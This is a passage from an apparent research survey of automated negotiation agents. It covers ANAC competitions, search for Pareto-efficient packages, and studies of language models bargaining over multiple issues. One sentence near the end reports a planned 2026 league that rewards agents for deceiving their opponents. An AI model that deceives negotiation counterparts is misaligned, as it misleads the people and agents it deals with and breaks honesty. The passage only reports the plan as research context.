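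The rules also account for a large part of the welfare scores. In half of the scenarios, an agent that failed to reach a deal still received a reservation value of 0.75. Two agents that failed to agree therefore had a joint welfare of 1.5 before any discounting, so a score near 1.6 doesn't prove that the agents found good packages.

### Separating search from missing information

In *Searching for Pareto Efficient Agreement Candidates based on Frequency Model*, Mori and Ito tested search on its own, using utilities from the 2014 competition. They compared simulated annealing with random search at finding the package that gives an agent its maximum utility of 1. Each method was allowed 9,205 evaluations per attempt, and they repeated each search 10,000 times.

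Mori and Ito then measured what the resulting offers were worth to the opponent. One agent proposed the package that annealing had found. The other also searched near the opponent's past offers and went through the issues one at a time, switching to the value the opponent had offered most often whenever this kept its own utility above its target. The table shows the average results for the two utilities they tested at each size.

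| Issues | Own utility, annealing | Own utility, random search | Opponent's utility, annealing alone | Opponent's utility, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Annealing found an almost perfect package after examining a tiny fraction of the 10⁴⁰ possibilities. An agent can therefore search its own utility quickly in these domains, though no method could guarantee the result. Random search was nearly as good as annealing with ten issues but much worse with thirty, so a test on a small domain would not have shown the difference.

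The last two columns show how much the opponent loses when the proposer lacks information about its preferences. Both agents proposed packages at the top of their own utility range, but the opponent got 0.09 to 0.21 more when the proposer copied the opponent's frequent values. Many packages must have been nearly tied for the proposer, and annealing alone could not identify which of them the opponent liked best. An exactly solved tradeoff can be inefficient for the same reason. However, the experiment covers only one end of the frontier. Finding a good compromise in the middle is a different search that depends more on knowing the opponent's utility.

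After the competition, Aydoğan and colleagues ran 21,600 more negotiations between five of the best agents. They generated 108 scenarios with 2, 10 or 50 issues and 1 to 100 constraints, and measured each agent's average distance to the nearest Pareto optimal package. Utilities ranged from 0 to 1.

| Agent | 2 issues | 10 issues | 50 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentM | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| Gangster | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.177 |
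| WhaleAgent | 0.117 | 0.088 | 0.145 |
| E2Agent | 0.214 | 0.127 | 0.198 |
| DoNA | 0.384 | 0.217 | 0.445 |

In the column for two issues, there are only 100 packages, and an agent can evaluate all of them in a fraction of a second. The three best agents were still about 0.1 from the frontier on average, no closer than with ten billion packages, so the difficulty of computation can't have caused this distance. The agents either chose badly because they didn't know the opponent's utility, or failed to agree at all.

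Failed negotiations probably account for much of it. In the competition final, agents that reached agreement more often tended to have higher social welfare (correlation 0.87). The correlation between social welfare and distance to the frontier was −0.9994, as one would expect if a few failures far from the frontier dominate both averages.

As the number of issues rises from 10 to 50, the distance for the three best agents increases by 0.06 to 0.09. Some of this increase may be due to harder search, but having more issues also makes it harder to learn what the opponent wants in three minutes. The frontier for 50 issues can't have been computed by complete enumeration, so the distances in that column are less certain.

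DoNA's results show how much the opponents matter. It ranked second by its own utility in the competition but last of the five agents in the later tests, where the other agents were stronger and the scenarios were different. It was weakest with 50 issues, where its own utility averaged 0.26 and the other four agents got between 0.44 and 0.48.

Social welfare can also mislead about which scenarios are hard to search. AgentM's social welfare averaged 1.37 when a few constraints covered most of the issues and the rest covered only a few, and 0.82 when the number of issues per constraint was random. It was lower in the random scenarios because less utility was available, and AgentM came closer to the frontier there, at a distance of 0.082 compared with 0.123.

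### From large domains to several deals

Later competitions mostly moved on to other problems. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) notes that they turned to negotiations among more than two parties and to specific applications. Its agent plans by tree search, simulating how a negotiation might continue after each possible offer. The researchers tested it only on the ten-issue version of the 2014 domains, to keep the computation manageable. According to *ChargingBoul* (2025), the main league in 2022 scored agents with a linear additive utility. This made it easy for an agent to find its own best package. The ChargingBoul agent missed first place for individual utility by 0.001.

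The 2025 competition brought back interdependence in a different form, as Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. One agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its utility depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter gets only the value of the best job offer. In another, a buyer wants a specific total quantity from several sellers and loses utility if it ends up with more or less.

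The agent has to decide on each deal before it knows the later ones, and the number of combined outcomes grows exponentially with the number of opponents. Ten opponents with 20 possible outcomes each give about 10¹³ combinations. Memory was the biggest difficulty because tables of combined outcomes became too large to store. Some teams used dynamic programming, some sampled the combinations, and others aimed for a target that they adjusted during the negotiations.

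RUFL and SAC Agent tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL built a tree of possible future deals to a fixed depth and estimated the probability of each. SAC Agent learned how fast to concede by reinforcement learning and acted as if there would be no further deals. UFunATAgent, which came third with 0.382, also ignored future deals. The organisers argue that ignoring them limits an agent's performance. If it does, the loss here was small or was offset by good bargaining.

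For 2026 the organisers planned a league that also rewards agents for deceiving their opponents. Such a contest tests how agents use and hide information, but it gives little evidence of whether they could find the best package if they knew both sides' utilities.

### Language models that miss easy tradeoffs

Several recent experiments have language models negotiate over multiple issues and score the results for efficiency. When payoffs are linear, a short program could find the best tradeoff, so any lost efficiency comes from how the models bargain or from information they lack.

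Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models play the buyer and seller of a car and negotiate ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each side's utility was a weighted sum, so the value of one term did not depend on the others. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and varied which side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

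With no such information, the two sides' normalised utilities added up to 1.096 on average. When both sides had the summary, the total rose to only 1.148. The models' written reasoning shows that they usually recognised the partner's priorities early, but then often conceded on them without getting anything important to themselves in return. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell.

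The first price either side mentioned predicted the final agreement much better than the actual weights did. Cosentino and colleagues also required each model to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may trade better.

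*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) also uses a problem whose optimum is easy to compute, in this case by linear programming. People, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update their beliefs by the rules of probability) played the same trading game. The language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received. People made concessions to be fair, while the Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and often refused offers. Negotiators that behave this differently could still produce the same total surplus and so receive the same efficiency score.

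*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that language models reach agreements much more easily than they reach efficient ones. In its 160 tasks, the frontier is a straight line on which the two normalised utilities sum to 1, and a contract counts as efficient if it is within 0.05 of that line. Claude reached the frontier in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's contracts were both efficient and reasonably fair.

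*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports better results. In its environments without random events, the researchers found the exact frontier by listing every possible contract. For several pairs of models, the average of three contracts was close to the frontier or on it. Language models can evidently find efficient deals in some problems of this size, but problems small enough to solve by listing every contract are a weak test of search.

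The 2014 domains would be a stronger test. Researchers could give a language model both agents' utilities, ask for the best package that meets a stated fallback, and compare the answer with what annealing or a global solver finds in the same time. Any shortfall would come from the computation, because the model would not have to persuade an opponent or guess its utilities.
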